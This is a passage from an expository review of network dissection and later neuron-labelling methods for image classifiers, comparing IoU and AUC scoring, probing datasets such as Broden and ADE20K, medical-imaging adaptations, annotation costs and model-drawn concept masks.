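Their main example is unit 205 in the third block of the scene-trained ResNet18. "Car" has the highest IoU for this unit, but "ocean" has the highest AUC. Ocean scenes are among the images that activate the unit most, yet "ocean" has an IoU of 0.

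Both results can be true. An IoU of 0 means that no pixel above the unit's cut value lies on the ocean mask. If the unit is moderately active across an ocean picture, its average is high even though no location reaches the top 0.5 per cent. The two methods then disagree because one averages and the other thresholds, as much as because one uses AUC and the other IoU. The original method would also have left this unit without a label, since nothing in that block reaches 0.04 and "car" is only the best of several poor matches.

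The same paper scores each method's labels on both measures. These are averages over all units in a layer:

| Layer | IoU of dissection labels | AUC of dissection labels | IoU of INVERT labels | AUC of INVERT labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, block 3 | 0.012 | 0.55 | 0.001 | 0.88 |
| DenseNet161, dense block 4 | 0.015 | 0.69 | 0.001 | 0.90 |
| DenseNet161, features | 0.036 | 0.74 | 0.002 | 0.89 |
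| ResNet18, block 4 | 0.058 | 0.84 | 0.006 | 0.90 |

As expected, each method does best on the measure it maximises. The second and third columns show that the AUC of the dissection labels rises with their IoU. Where the average IoU is 0.012, the labels hardly separate images better than chance, and where it is 0.058, they do so fairly well. This comes from only four layers, but it gives some independent support for a cut-off of around 0.04, which is more than the original papers provide.

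Bykov and colleagues also tested both methods on output units, whose correct concept is known because the network was trained to produce it. In two segmentation networks, dissection found the right class for 95 per cent of the units, and INVERT did so for 95 and 99 per cent. In three ImageNet classifiers, dissection found the right class for only 19 to 20 per cent of the units, compared with 73 to 87 per cent for INVERT.

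The second comparison puts dissection at a disadvantage because a classifier's output unit gives a single number per image and no activation map. Its activation mask therefore covers either the whole image or none of it. The concept masks were filled-in bounding boxes, so the activation mask can overlap more with a related class that tends to fill the frame than with the correct class. The segmentation networks are closer to what dissection was designed for, and there IoU almost always gives the correct label.

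AUC is also biased, towards narrow concepts. A single class that covers very few images usually gets the highest AUC, so INVERT lets the user set a minimum share of the dataset that a label must cover. For one ResNet18 unit, raising this minimum changed the label from three kinds of large vehicle to public transport and motor vehicles other than cars, and the AUC fell from 0.96 to 0.82. Like τ, the minimum share is a matter of choice.

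INVERT also reports a p-value for each label, which network dissection does not. This p-value is easy to overrate because INVERT picks the best match from many concepts. With the 1,473 ImageNet concepts in the paper, a unit that responds to no concept in particular would pass a test at the 0.05 level for about 74 of them by chance.

### Testing labels on generated images

All these scores reuse labelled photographs. *CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) instead tests a label on generated images. A text-to-image model produces 50 pictures from the label, and the network processes them along with a control set of ordinary photographs. If the label is good, the generated pictures should activate the unit more than the controls do. The comparison uses AUC and the mean activation difference (MAD), which is the gap between the two average activations divided by the standard deviation of the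 control activations.

The first check of the procedure used output units. The average AUC was 0.98 or 0.99 in all four networks when the label was the correct class name, and between 0.44 and 0.49 when it was a random one. The units responded slightly more strongly to generated pictures than to real ones of the same class.

They then compared labelling methods on 50 random units from a late layer in each of six networks. INVERT had average AUCs between 0.73 and 0.96. CLIP-Dissect, which picks words using a model that matches images to text, had between 0.78 and 0.95. MILAN, which writes free descriptions, had between 0.44 and 0.65, often no better than guessing. In a separate test on ResNet18, scores were generally lower in earlier layers, much as the human raters were less likely to accept dissection labels for AlexNet's earlier layers.

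Kopf and colleagues describe network dissection as the pioneer of the field but did not benchmark it, so it is not in this ranking. In the main comparison, they limited INVERT to single concepts, which gave its labels the same form as dissection labels. But INVERT chose its labels by AUC, and they acknowledge that this may favour it in a test that uses AUC. Dissection's colour and texture labels would also be hard to test, because image generators have trouble with abstract prompts such as "white objects".

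### Sanity checks for the metrics

Oikarinen and colleagues brought 19 evaluation methods into one framework and proposed two checks of whether a metric responds when a label is plainly wrong. The Missing Labels Test uses concept labels that leave out correct examples, and the Extra Labels Test uses labels that include wrong ones. A sound metric should give a lower score in both cases.

Many common practices fail, including AUC, MAD, evaluation on only the most strongly activating inputs, and evaluation on a mixture of top and random inputs. The paper warns against relying on any of these alone.

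AUC fails because it hardly moves when labels are missing. Suppose 50 images out of 50,000 show a dog and a unit responds to all of them. If 25 lose the label, the other 25 still rank above nearly everything else. For the same reason, a label that is too narrow, such as "pug" for a unit that responds to every dog, would score almost as well as "dog" in both INVERT and CoSy.

Looking only at the strongest activations has the opposite weakness, because it does not rule out labels that are too broad. If all the top images show dogs, they also all show animals, so "animal" passes as easily as "dog".

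Oikarinen and colleagues do not list IoU among the metrics that fail, and its formula implies that it should pass, because missing labels shrink the overlap and extra labels enlarge the area covered by either mask. How much the score falls depends on the size of the concept, as this invented example shows for a unit with 1,000 firing pixels. The third column shows the effect of removing half of the concept's labelled pixels at random, and the fourth shows the effect of doubling their number by adding pixels on which the unit does not fire.

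| Concept | Original IoU | Half the labels missing | Twice as many labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 pixels, 60 shared | 0.058 | 0.029 | 0.053 |
| 1,000 pixels, 400 shared | 0.250 | 0.154 | 0.154 |
| 18,000 pixels, 800 shared | 0.044 | 0.042 | 0.022 |

The concept in the last row is roughly the size of an average colour at the usual τ. Half of its labels could be missing and the unit would still count as a detector. For a concept much smaller than the activation mask, extra labels, rather than missing ones, barely change IoU. Unlike AUC, IoU therefore reacts to both kinds of error, but it reacts strongly to both only when the two masks are similar in size.

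### Why wide layers have more unique detectors

Comparisons between networks rest on the number of unique detectors, and this number depends on how many units a layer has. Every extra unit is another chance to match a concept that is still missing. If each unit has a probability $q_c$ of matching concept $c$, independently of the others, a layer with $n$ units has an expected

$$\sum_c \left(1 - (1 - q_c)^n\right)$$

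unique detectors. Take 100 concepts, each with a probability of 0.005. A layer of 256 units would then cover about 72 of them, one of 512 units about 92, and one of 2,048 units practically all. The units are equally good in all three layers.

Dividing by the number of units overcorrects. The same three layers would have 0.28, 0.18 and 0.05 unique detectors per unit, which makes the narrowest look best. This happens because many units share a label. Freiesleben points out that up to 37 units in ResNet match "airplane", and together they add only one to the count. ResNet leads on the plain count but falls behind VGG on the ratio, as expected given its wide last layer. VGG's lead over AlexNet is more informative, because the ratio favours narrow layers and AlexNet's is narrower.

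To test the effect of width, Bau and colleagues widened AlexNet's fifth layer from 256 to 768 units, replaced the fully connected layers after it with a simple average, and trained the network on Places365. Accuracy fell by half a percentage point, while the number of unique detectors rose considerably. Since the layers after the fifth changed too, width may not account for the whole increase.

Increasing the number of units further, to 1,024 and 2,048, added few new concepts. The authors suggest that AlexNet may be unable to separate more factors, or that recognising scenes may not require more. The formula predicts a similar plateau once most of the concepts that the units can match have a detector, so the plateau does not show which explanation is right.

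A fairer comparison would use the same number of units from each network. Ecologists compare species counts from samples of different sizes by drawing equal random subsamples and averaging the counts. For dissection, one could draw 256 units at random from each layer, count the unique detectors among them, and average the count over many draws. This requires only the labels and scores the method has already produced.

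## The concept dataset and what it leaves out

The probing dataset supplies both the words that can become labels and the images used to test them. A unit that responds to something the dataset has no word for gets a wrong label or none, even if many images show that thing. Having the word doesn't help if the images don't show what the unit responds to.

Bau and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on the dataset's words. They write that it works "only as well as the underlying data set" and say that later versions of Broden will have more concepts. Neither their paper nor its longer successor tests how changing the images affects a network's labels.

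### What Broden contains

Broden has 63,305 images, as Dos Santos Ferreira (2025) notes in the slide presentation *In Review of Network Dissection*. Zhou and colleagues give the number of concepts in each category and the average number of images per concept. Multiplying the two gives the number of image labels.

| Category | Concepts | Average images per concept | Image labels | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
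| Scenes | 468 | 38 | 17,784 | ADE20K |
| Objects | 584 | 491 | 286,744 | ADE20K, Pascal-Context |
| Parts | 234 | 854 | 199,836 | ADE20K, Pascal-Part |
| Materials | 32 | 1,703 | 54,496 | OpenSurfaces |
| Textures | 47 | 140 | 6,580 | Describable Textures Dataset |
| Colours | 11 | 59,250 | 651,750 | generated automatically |

The six categories add up to 1,376 concepts, but the paper gives a total of 1,197. It does not explain the difference, which may arise because a word that occurs in two categories counts only once in the total.

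Colours make up less than 1 per cent of the words but more than half of the image labels, and the average colour appears in about 94 per cent of the images. Texture words appear in at most 6,580 images, about a tenth of the dataset. Since the method scores a texture only on images with texture labels, a unit's behaviour on the other nine tenths doesn't affect its score for "dotted" or "chequered".

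The team kept only concepts with at least ten images, which still allows very rare ones. If each scene-labelled image has one scene word, a word with ten images covers about 0.056 per cent of the pixels in that category. A unit that fires on 0.5 per cent of the category's pixels would have to fire on 38 per cent of the area of those ten images to pass the detector cut-off. This is possible, but the label would then be based on ten photographs and could reflect something else they have in common.

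To combine the collections, the team merged synonyms so that each concept corresponds to an English word, and dropped distinctions of position such as "left" and "top". They also excluded 29 synonyms they considered too general, such as "machine" for "car". A black pixel that Pascal-Part labels "left front cat leg" has three labels in Broden: "cat", "leg" and "black". Merging labels in this way gives each word more images, but a unit that responds only to left legs can at best be labelled "leg".

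### Words that are missing, too broad or merely close

Zhou and colleagues give "the corner of a room" as an example of a missing concept. Broden's indoor photographs must show many corners, but the dataset has no label for them. A unit that detects corners would fire on small pieces of wall, floor and ceiling. These surfaces are labeled, but a corner takes up so little of any wall that the unit would score low on "wall".

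*Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* describes a unit in a scene classifier that seems to respond to shops or shop windows. ADE20K has no label for either, so the method labeled the unit "trade name", with an IoU of 0.093, evidently because the signs on shop fronts were the nearest thing with a label. When the researchers added the missing words and used a model to draw the masks, the unit's new label included those words and had a higher IoU.

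The nearest available word may also be too broad. Suppose a unit fires on exactly the legs of wooden stools, another of Zhou and colleagues' examples, and the nearest word is "chair". All the firing pixels lie on chairs, so the IoU equals the share of chair pixels that belong to stool legs. If that share is 3 per cent, the score is 0.03 and the unit gets no label. If it is 6 per cent, the unit is labelled a "chair" detector, which is true but doesn't show that it responds only to stool legs.

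In another kind of error, the algorithm labelled one unit "crosswalk" where people had written "horizontal lines", and another "chequered" where they had written "windows". A crosswalk is a set of lines, often horizontal in a photograph, so the first label names one thing that has the pattern instead of the pattern itself. A missing word is a less likely cause of the second error, because ADE20K has a label for windows, "windowpane". That unit may respond to any grid of light and dark squares, and may overlap better with the texture images than with windows in general, so adding more words would not necessarily correct its label.

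Some units respond to more than their label covers. Among the sample detectors in both papers, one GoogLeNet unit fires on horses as well as dogs, and another fires on white ellipsoids as well as jets. The labels "dog" and "airplane" would be accurate for many of the pixels but would make the units seem more selective than they are. A user could notice this in the images that activate each unit most, but not from the label and score.

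### What a low score leaves open

A high IoU is evidence that the pixels where a unit fires coincide with a concept in the probing images. A low IoU with every concept is much weaker evidence about the unit, because it has many possible causes and the score does not distinguish between them. The unit may respond to a mixture that nobody could describe, to something that has no word, to a small part of something that has one, or to something that the images rarely show.

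Human descriptions give a rough idea of how much the limited vocabulary matters. People could describe 76 per cent of the units in AlexNet's fifth layer, while network dissection labels only 39 per cent of the units in the layer shown on the MIT results page. The activation threshold and the cut-off also contribute to such a gap, but it would still be a mistake to call the other 61 per cent uninterpretable.

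Broden's choice of concepts can also favour one network over another. Most of its object and scene labels come from ADE20K, a dataset made for describing scenes. Networks trained on scenes had more unique detectors than networks trained on ImageNet. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the many objects that make up a scene, but the vocabulary could also be part of the reason. ImageNet separates dozens of dog breeds, and when the team retrained a scene network on it, several units turned into dog detectors. Even if those units distinguished five breeds, network dissection with Broden would label them all "dog" and count them as one concept. Repeating the comparison with dog breeds added to the vocabulary could show how much of the scene networks' lead remains.

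### One network and two probing datasets

In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (CVPR 2023), Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues kept the network fixed and changed the probing dataset. They dissected a ResNet18, trained to recognise the 365 scene classes of Places365, once with the ADE20K part of Broden (19,733 images) and once with the Pascal part (10,103 images). Of the 512 units in the layer before the output, 123 passed the cut-off of 0.04 with both datasets.

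The paper reports that 60 of the 123 units received very different labels. The appendix of a longer version, *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (2022), lists all the units and counts 69. Neither version explains the discrepancy, which puts the share somewhere between 49 and 56 per cent. These are some of the units:

| Unit | ADE20K label | IoU | Pascal label | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
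| 386 | autobus | 0.067 | bus | 0.200 |
| 172 | car | 0.055 | bus | 0.101 |
| 102 | bathtub | 0.040 | cat | 0.055 |
| 239 | pool table | 0.069 | horse | 0.171 |
| 257 | tent | 0.042 | bus | 0.279 |
| 446 | pool table | 0.193 | tv monitor | 0.086 |

Unit 386 has the same label in both, apart from the spelling. Unit 172 is one of the 69 disagreements, although its two labels, car and bus, are related. Two others change from "sea" or "water" to "boat". Some of the disagreements are therefore minor, but many are not, even among units with high scores. Seven units have the ADE20K label "pool table", and their Pascal labels are airplane, ceiling, horse, food, bird, motorbike and tv monitor.

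The comparison also leaves out any unit that passed the cut-off with only one of the datasets. Such a unit would be a detector in one report and unlabelled in the other, so the two dissections of the whole layer may differ more than the 123 units suggest.

Ramaswamy and colleagues concluded that polysemantic units, which would respond to both concepts, were not the reason. They scored each unit on its other label as well, and only 7 of the 69 exceeded 0.04 for both concepts.

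The check is weaker than it looks because the two collections sometimes use different names for the same thing. ADE20K has "autobus", "plane" and "railroad train" where Pascal has "bus", "airplane" and "train". Of the 69 units, 18 have one of those three Pascal labels, and all 18 score 0.0 for that word on ADE20K in the table. A word with no ADE20K masks would score 0.0 even if the unit fired on the object there. The table shows only that the ADE20K name, such as "autobus", scored no higher than the winning label. For unit 257 this limit is informative, because the score is at most 0.042 on ADE20K against 0.279 on Pascal. For the unit labelled "pool table" on ADE20K and "airplane" on Pascal, the limit is 0.135, which is high enough to allow for airplanes as a second concept.

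### How the images change a label

Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the two collections lead to different labels because their images show different things. Dogs appear in 12.0 per cent of the Pascal images and 0.5 per cent of the ADE20K images. The same kind of scene can also look different. Pascal's bedrooms tend to show a person or an animal asleep on a bed, with little of the room visible, while ADE20K shows whole bedrooms.

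The activation threshold $T_k$ makes this difference matter more, because it always selects the top 0.5 per cent of a unit's activations, whatever the images show. If the dataset has little of what the unit prefers, most of the activation mask will cover whatever activates the unit next most strongly.

Take an invented unit that responds most strongly to dogs and less strongly to sofas, and suppose that dogs fill a fifth of every image in which they appear. They then cover 2.4 per cent of the pixels in Pascal and 0.1 per cent in ADE20K. In Pascal, the whole activation mask can lie on dogs, and the IoU with "dog" is $0.5/2.4$, or 0.21. In ADE20K, at least four fifths of the mask must lie on something else. Say the unit covers half of the dog pixels there, which gives

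$$\mathrm{IoU}_{\text{dog}} = \frac{0.05}{0.5 + 0.1 - 0.05} \approx 0.09$$

If another 0.3 per cent of all pixels are firing pixels on sofas, and sofas cover 2 per cent of the dataset, then

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{\text{sofa}} = \frac{0.3}{0.5 + 2 - 0.3} \approx 0.14$$

The unit becomes a sofa detector, although nothing about the network has changed and both words were available each time.

A user can easily check whether the probing dataset activates a unit strongly by computing $T_k$ on the network's own training images, which need no labels for this, and counting how many pixels of the probing dataset exceed it. If hardly any do, the unit's label describes a weaker response.

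In *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations*, Ramaswamy and colleagues measured the mismatch for the network as a whole. They retrained only its last layer on the probing images and tested how often the retrained network reproduced the original's predictions. It did so for 75.7 per cent of the ADE20K images and 63.7 per cent of the Pascal images. They treat these figures as upper limits on how much of the network's behaviour an explanation based on each dataset can capture.

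The small number of training examples may explain part of the shortfall. The test used 60 per cent of each collection for training, or about 17 Pascal images and 32 ADE20K images for each of the 365 scenes. Pascal's lower figure could therefore reflect its size as well as its content. The same test gave 89.3 per cent on a collection of bird photographs, where the probing images resembled the training images.

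Other methods that depend on a probing dataset have the same problem. TCAV represents a concept as a direction in a layer's activation space. For 32 concepts, the directions learned from the two datasets had an average cosine similarity of about 0.09, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. Each direction separated images with and without its concept well on its own dataset. Many different directions can do that in a large layer, so a direction learned from one dataset is not the only candidate for a concept, even though the low similarity doesn't show that either direction is wrong.

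### Which concepts a network can learn, and how many people can use

In the same paper, Ramaswamy and colleagues tested whether the words in Broden are suitable for explaining scene classes. If a network recognises a bathroom by its toilet and bathtub, those objects should be easier to learn than "bathroom". They took image features from a ResNet18 trained on ImageNet and fitted a linear classifier for each concept. They scored the classifiers by normalised average precision, which allows fair comparison between common and rare categories.

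The median score was 7.6 per cent for Broden concepts and 37.5 per cent for the Places365 classes. The class "bathroom" scored 43.3 per cent, while the five concepts that counted most towards its explanation scored between 9.6 per cent ("screen door") and 39.9 per cent ("toilet"). All ten classes examined in this way had at least one concept in their explanation that was harder to learn than the class.

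The comparison favours the classes because a whole network was trained on Places365 to recognise them, while each concept got only a linear classifier on features learned for another task. Using features from a network trained on Places365 made no significant difference, which partly answers this objection, but the concepts still had far fewer examples than the classes. The figures show that many Broden concepts are hard to detect from ordinary image features. They leave open whether the network could have learned those concepts.

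If a classifier that combines all the units in a layer can barely predict "screen door", a single unit with that label is more likely to respond to something that often occurs alongside screen doors. This is a reason to distrust some of the labels that network dissection assigns. A user could run this check on each label, using the layer they are dissecting.

The team also recruited 125 participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk and showed them photographs with explanations that added up the weights of the concepts present. Participants marked the concepts they saw and then guessed which of four scenes the network had predicted. One group saw ten example images for each class instead of concepts.

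| Explanation | Concepts in the image that participants recognised | Median time per image | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 s | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 s | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 s | 63.6% |
| Example images | – | 11.6 s | 60.0% |

With more concepts, people took longer and missed more of them, and their guesses did not improve. The advantage over example images is small compared with the variation between participants (standard deviations of 22 to 30 percentage points). When participants chose between explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 concepts, 82 per cent preferred 8, 16 or 32, and 6 per cent preferred 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend at most 32.

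That limit applies less directly to network dissection than the paper implies. The paper lists the method among those that use far too many concepts, because it draws on all 1,197 in Broden, but a person reading a dissection label sees one word per unit. A long list helps the search, and it burdens the reader only when someone combines many units to explain a prediction or summarises a layer by its 61 different concepts. Shortening the list to 32 words before scoring would make the problem of missing words much worse.

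Their other main recommendation, which applies directly to dissection, is to choose probing images that resemble the training images. They add that this is hard to do because few image collections have concept labels. They tested dissection on only one network, so the share of labels that change may differ for other networks.

### A bird classifier probed with rooms and streets

A more extreme mismatch appears in a 2025 experiment from *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, which examined 2,048 units of a ResNet50 trained to tell bird species apart. The bird photographs, from the CUB dataset, came without the concept masks that the method needs, so one option was to use ADE20K, which includes images of rooms and streets.

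In the highest of five activation ranges, the best matches included "pool table", with an IoU of 0.328, and "car", with 0.22. Both would look like excellent detectors. For comparison, the best example on Bau and colleagues' project page scores 0.293, although the two studies select activations differently. Recognizing pool tables or cars doesn't help a bird classifier, and CUB has no labels for them.

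The paper calls such matches hallucinations of the network. The unit does fire on the pool tables in ADE20K, but this overlap does not show what the unit does for the classifier. It may respond to large, smooth areas of one strong colour, which could help to identify some birds and would also pick out a pool table, though the experiment did not test this.

The researchers compared this with two alternatives in which models drew masks on the bird photographs themselves. One model could only output the words of COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. The other accepted a list of bird species, colours, shapes and body parts that the researchers had written. In a user study, 100 participants rated from 1 to 5 how many of the concepts in a label fitted the highlighted areas and how many were relevant to the task.

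| Images | Words | Average IoU, highest range | Firing pixels that the label covers | Fit | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADE20K | ADE20K | 0.052 | 14% | 3.17 | 1.51 |
| Birds | COCO | 0.029 | 67% | 3.83 | 2.59 |
| Birds | written for birds | 0.077 | 19% | 3.32 | 4.30 |

The images in the middle row are suitable, but the labels are too broad, as "chair" is for a stool leg. Labels such as "bird" and "animal" cover most of the pixels where the units fire, yet the units fire on only about 3 per cent of the labelled area. In the ADE20K row, both the images and the labels are unsuitable.

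Participants thought that the ADE20K labels fitted the highlighted areas almost as well as the labels written for birds, but rated them less relevant (1.51, compared with 4.30 for the bird labels). The usual way to check a label, looking at the top images, would not have revealed this problem because those images came from the same unsuitable dataset. An image with a pool table highlighted supports the label "pool table", so someone also has to ask whether the network ever needed to recognise pool tables.

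### Medical images

Broden is of no use for networks that read medical scans. Researchers have dealt with this in several ways, each keeping a different part of the original method.

In *Expert identification of visual primitives used by CNNs during mammogram classification*, Wu, Peck and colleagues (2018) had experts describe units instead of labeling them from the word list. They retrained four image networks to detect cancer in a public collection of 2,500 mammography studies. The collection includes outlines of lesions but no masks for the many other things a radiologist looks at. The team therefore used the part of network dissection that finds and highlights each unit's strongest responses, and skipped the comparison with concept masks. Two breast radiologists and a medical physicist looked at the highlighted patches and described what they saw.

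They then compared the descriptions of 134 units with BI-RADS, the standard vocabulary for describing breast images. Many matched a BI-RADS category, such as "masses with spiculated edge" or "calcifications, innumerable", although the networks had only learned to separate patches with cancer from those without. One clear unit responded to the pectoral muscle but matched no BI-RADS category, so it would have gone unlabelled even with a vocabulary made by specialists. Other units responded to a mix of masses and calcifications or had no apparent connection with cancer.

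Experts can name concepts that no list contains, but they work slowly. Each survey covered 40 to 50 units because the layers had too many for three readers to examine. Some units were chosen because their top patches mostly showed cancer, so the results don't give the share of interpretable units in a whole layer. The method also produces no score, and the experts were among the paper's authors. In a follow-up, *DeepMiner* (2018), experts examined 60 units that often influenced the network's decisions. At least one expert recognised a medical phenomenon in 45 of them, and requiring the experts to agree could only have lowered that number.

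For chest X-rays, *Towards Semantic Interpretation of Thoracic Disease and COVID-19 Diagnosis Models* (2021) kept the IoU score but replaced Broden with boxes marking eight diseases in the NIH ChestX-ray8 collection and outlined regions in a set of COVID-19 scans. Scoring remains automatic, but the list of concepts is very short. It has no label for a rib or a collarbone, so a unit that responded to either could only match a nearby disease or nothing.

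The paper also computes each concept's IoU only over images that contain the concept, while the original method includes every image with a label of the same category. A unit that fires on the same spot in every chest image therefore isn't penalized for firing on healthy chests. The paper's scores are not comparable with scores on Broden, even when the cut-off is the same.

*Mammo-CLIP Dissect* (2025), a more recent study of mammogram networks, uses a long list of words written for the purpose and matches them to units by similarity instead of overlap. It reports that the network had learned 298 concepts and had not learned 465 others. Only 129 of those 465 relate to mammography. The rest are environmental and natural words, which one would hope such a network had not learned.

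The totals also depend on how the concept list divides its terms. It contains both "amorphous" and "amorphous calcification", and both "extremely" and "extremely dense". When only one form matched a unit, the researchers removed the other from their list of missing mammography concepts. Otherwise, the network would have appeared to lack a concept that one of its units had matched under a slightly different name.

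## The cost of labelled masks, and masks drawn by models

Researchers examining the bird classifier and the mammogram networks had suitable images but no concept masks. Images are plentiful and a list of words is quick to write, but masks take a lot of work because someone has to outline and name every region in every image.

### Why dissection needs outlines

IoU compares two sets of pixels, so calculating it for "lamp" requires an outline of each lamp, not just a label recording that an image contains one. Outlines also separate concepts that tend to appear together. Suppose every bedroom photograph in a dataset shows both a bed and a pillow. The image labels for "bed" and "pillow" would be identical, and no score based on them could tell a bed unit from a pillow unit. But the pixels where the pillow unit fires would cover a small area that closely matches only the "pillow" mask.

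The outlines have to be complete as well as accurate, because dissection counts a concept as absent from any pixel not labelled with it. If an annotator outlines three of the five lamps in a photograph, a lamp unit loses IoU for firing on the other two. Broden's part labels probably have this problem. *Semantic Understanding of Scenes through the ADE20K Dataset* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) explains that the part labels are exhaustive in the 2,000 validation images but not in the 20,210 training images. Most of Broden's 19,733 ADE20K images must come from the training set, so units that respond to door knobs or wheel rims may score lower than they should.

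### The labour for 10,000 images

Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues (2016), in *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding*, published annotation times for their collection of street photographs from 50 cities. Detailed outlines, including quality control, took more than 1.5 hours per image on average. At that rate, a new probing dataset of 10,000 images would take

$$10{,}000 \times 1.5 \text{ hours} = 15{,}000 \text{ hours},$$

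or about eight years of full-time work for one person.

This estimate could be too high or too low. Street scenes are crowded, and simpler photographs would take less time. But the Cityscapes annotators chose from only 30 classes, while Broden has 1,197 concepts. Faster work seems possible even with a long list. A single expert annotated ADE20K's roughly 25,000 images, outlining an average of 29 segments in each. At 1.5 hours per image, that would have taken about 21 years, so the annotator must have worked much faster.

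Rough outlines take much less time to draw. For another 20,000 images, the Cityscapes annotators had less than 7 minutes per image and drew simple polygons that each had to stay inside one class. At that rate, 10,000 images would take under 1,170 hours, or about eight months. The rough polygons covered 67.5 per cent of the pixels, compared with 97.1 per cent for the detailed ones. Where the rough polygons did cover the image, 97 per cent of pixels had the same class in both versions.

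This trade-off could be worthwhile for dissection, because the polygons mostly miss pixels near the edges of objects, and an activation map of 13 by 13 numbers is too coarse to follow those edges anyway. The user would have to leave unlabelled pixels out of both the intersection and the union when computing IoU, instead of assuming the concept is absent there. Cordts and colleagues do this with unclear regions when they score segmentation models. Small objects would probably still be measured less accurately.

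Labelling more images at random is a slow way to fill gaps in the vocabulary. ADE20K's annotator added words as new things appeared, and by the end only about one in every 300 outlined objects belonged to a new class. At 19.5 objects per image, that is one new word for every 15 images, which take 23 hours to annotate in detail. The word would still fall short of Broden's minimum of ten images. Someone who needs a particular concept would do better to look for images that show it.

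### How far annotators agree

ADE20K's annotator labelled 61 of the images again six months later, and 82.4 per cent of the pixels got the same label both times. Two outside annotators with experience of image labelling also worked through 20 images. One differed from the expert on 58.5 per cent of the pixels and the other on 75 per cent. Zhou and colleagues sorted the differences by cause:

| Cause of the difference | Same annotator, six months apart | Better outside annotator |
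|---|---|---|
| Outline drawn differently | 5.7% | 7.9% |
| Different name | 6.0% | 14.9% |
| Object labelled only once | 5.9% | 35.8% |

The outside annotator drew outlines nearly as precisely as the expert, but labelled far fewer things. The two outside annotators averaged 16 segments per image, compared with the expert's 29.

In Cityscapes, two people labelling the same 30 images agreed on 96 per cent of the pixels, working with a short, fixed list of classes and the same quality control. Agreement falls when annotators can name whatever they see, but dissection benefits from that open vocabulary.

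Differences in naming probably harm dissection most, because they move a whole region from one concept to another. In one image, ADE20K's annotator called the same area "snow" in one round and "ground" in the other. Such cases are concentrated in a few images, since the median image had only 0.3 per cent of its pixels affected. A common concept would hardly change, but a concept with ten images could lose a tenth of its pixels if one region were renamed. Using a single annotator makes the names more consistent, but it also builds that person's habits into every label.

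### A segmentation model with a fixed vocabulary

The 2020 version of network dissection by Bau, Zhu and colleagues got its masks from a segmentation model. People still have to draw masks to train such a model, but it can then produce masks for any number of new images. A user can therefore choose probing images that resemble the network's training images, which is seldom possible when people have to draw the masks.

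However, the model can only mark the concepts it learned in training. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, by La Rosa and Gilpin, tests an updated version of this approach. It uses Mask2Former, a newer segmentation model trained on COCO's everyday photographs, and looks for labels of up to three concepts. Its labels for the bird classifier were mostly just "bird", because COCO's categories don't include bird species or wing colours.

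### Descriptions and similarity scores

Two other methods dispense with concept masks altogether. MILAN, introduced in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022), was a response to the fixed word list. The paper objects that earlier methods label only some of a network's units and cannot reveal behaviour that nobody expected. MILAN collects the image regions where a unit fires most strongly, and a captioning model writes a phrase for them. It looks for the description $d$ of the regions $E$ with the highest weighted pointwise mutual information:

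$$\log p(d \mid E) - \lambda \log p(d)$$

The first term favours phrases that fit the regions. The second, with weight $\lambda$, counts against phrases that would fit almost anything.

MILAN needs no outlines for a new set of images, but its captioning model had to be trained on people's descriptions of the top regions of many units. *LINE* (2026), which introduces a labelling method based on a language model, lists this set of descriptions among MILAN's requirements.

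Without concept masks, MILAN also cannot measure how much of a concept a unit misses. Kopf and colleagues object to evaluating MILAN by comparing its phrases with human descriptions of the same units. The people who wrote those descriptions had seen only each unit's top images, so the comparison does not test the rest of the unit's behaviour. In Kopf and colleagues' benchmark, described earlier, MILAN's descriptions were often no better than guesses.

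CLIP-Dissect (2023) uses CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. CLIP scores every probing image against every word on a list, and the method picks the word whose scores best match the unit's activations across the images. The images need no labels, and the method works even for units that output a single number. As *LINE* points out, the user still has to write the list of candidate words.

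CLIP-Dissect loses information about where in an image a unit fires. In the bedroom example, CLIP would give the same pictures high scores for "bed" and for "pillow", so a unit that fired only on pillows could get either label. CLIP-Dissect did well in the benchmark by Kopf and colleagues, but that benchmark averages each activation map into one number, so it does not test location either.

La Rosa and Gilpin did not compare their method with CLIP-Dissect, which does not show where in an image a unit fires. They regard such methods as complementary to theirs and say that no established procedure exists for comparing the two kinds. The choice therefore depends on whether the user needs to know the location.

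### Masks for any list of words

La Rosa and Gilpin's own method keeps the IoU score and lets the user choose any words. It uses open-vocabulary segmentation, in which a model marks the regions that match those words. The main experiments use a model called CAT-Seg.

The user first writes one or more lists of concepts. For each list, CAT-Seg assigns every pixel to the most likely concept from that list, producing one mask per concept. The method then divides each unit's activations into five ranges and searches for the best compositional label for each range, as in La Rosa's earlier work with clustering. Words that describe the same thing at different levels of detail, such as "cat" and "animal", should go on separate lists, because words on the same list compete for pixels.

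Drawing the masks with models took about 15 to 20 minutes on one graphics card for a dataset such as ADE20K's 2,000 validation images. At that rate, ten thousand images would take under two hours, whereas outlining them in detail by hand would take 15,000 hours.

La Rosa and Gilpin tested how masks drawn by models affect the labels given to 512 units in a ResNet18 trained on scenes. They probed the network with the ADE20K images three times, using human masks, masks from the COCO-trained model and masks from CAT-Seg. They gave CAT-Seg ADE20K's own vocabulary, so its version differed from the human one only in the source of the masks. The last column shows how many of the concepts in the labels were the same with human masks and CAT-Seg masks.

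| Activation range | IoU, human masks | IoU, fixed vocabulary | IoU, open vocabulary | Concepts shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 0.219 | 0.215 | 0.212 | 86% |
| 2 | 0.132 | 0.130 | 0.130 | 91% |
| 3 | 0.102 | 0.106 | 0.105 | 82% |
| 4 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.090 | 70% |
| 5 (highest) | 0.070 | 0.065 | 0.079 | 56% |

The main results table in the paper gives 0.130 for open-vocabulary masks in the third range, but that row repeats all three scores from the second range. The table above uses the appendix's figure of 0.105, which fits the other results. Another draft of the paper, *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, has the same repeated row.

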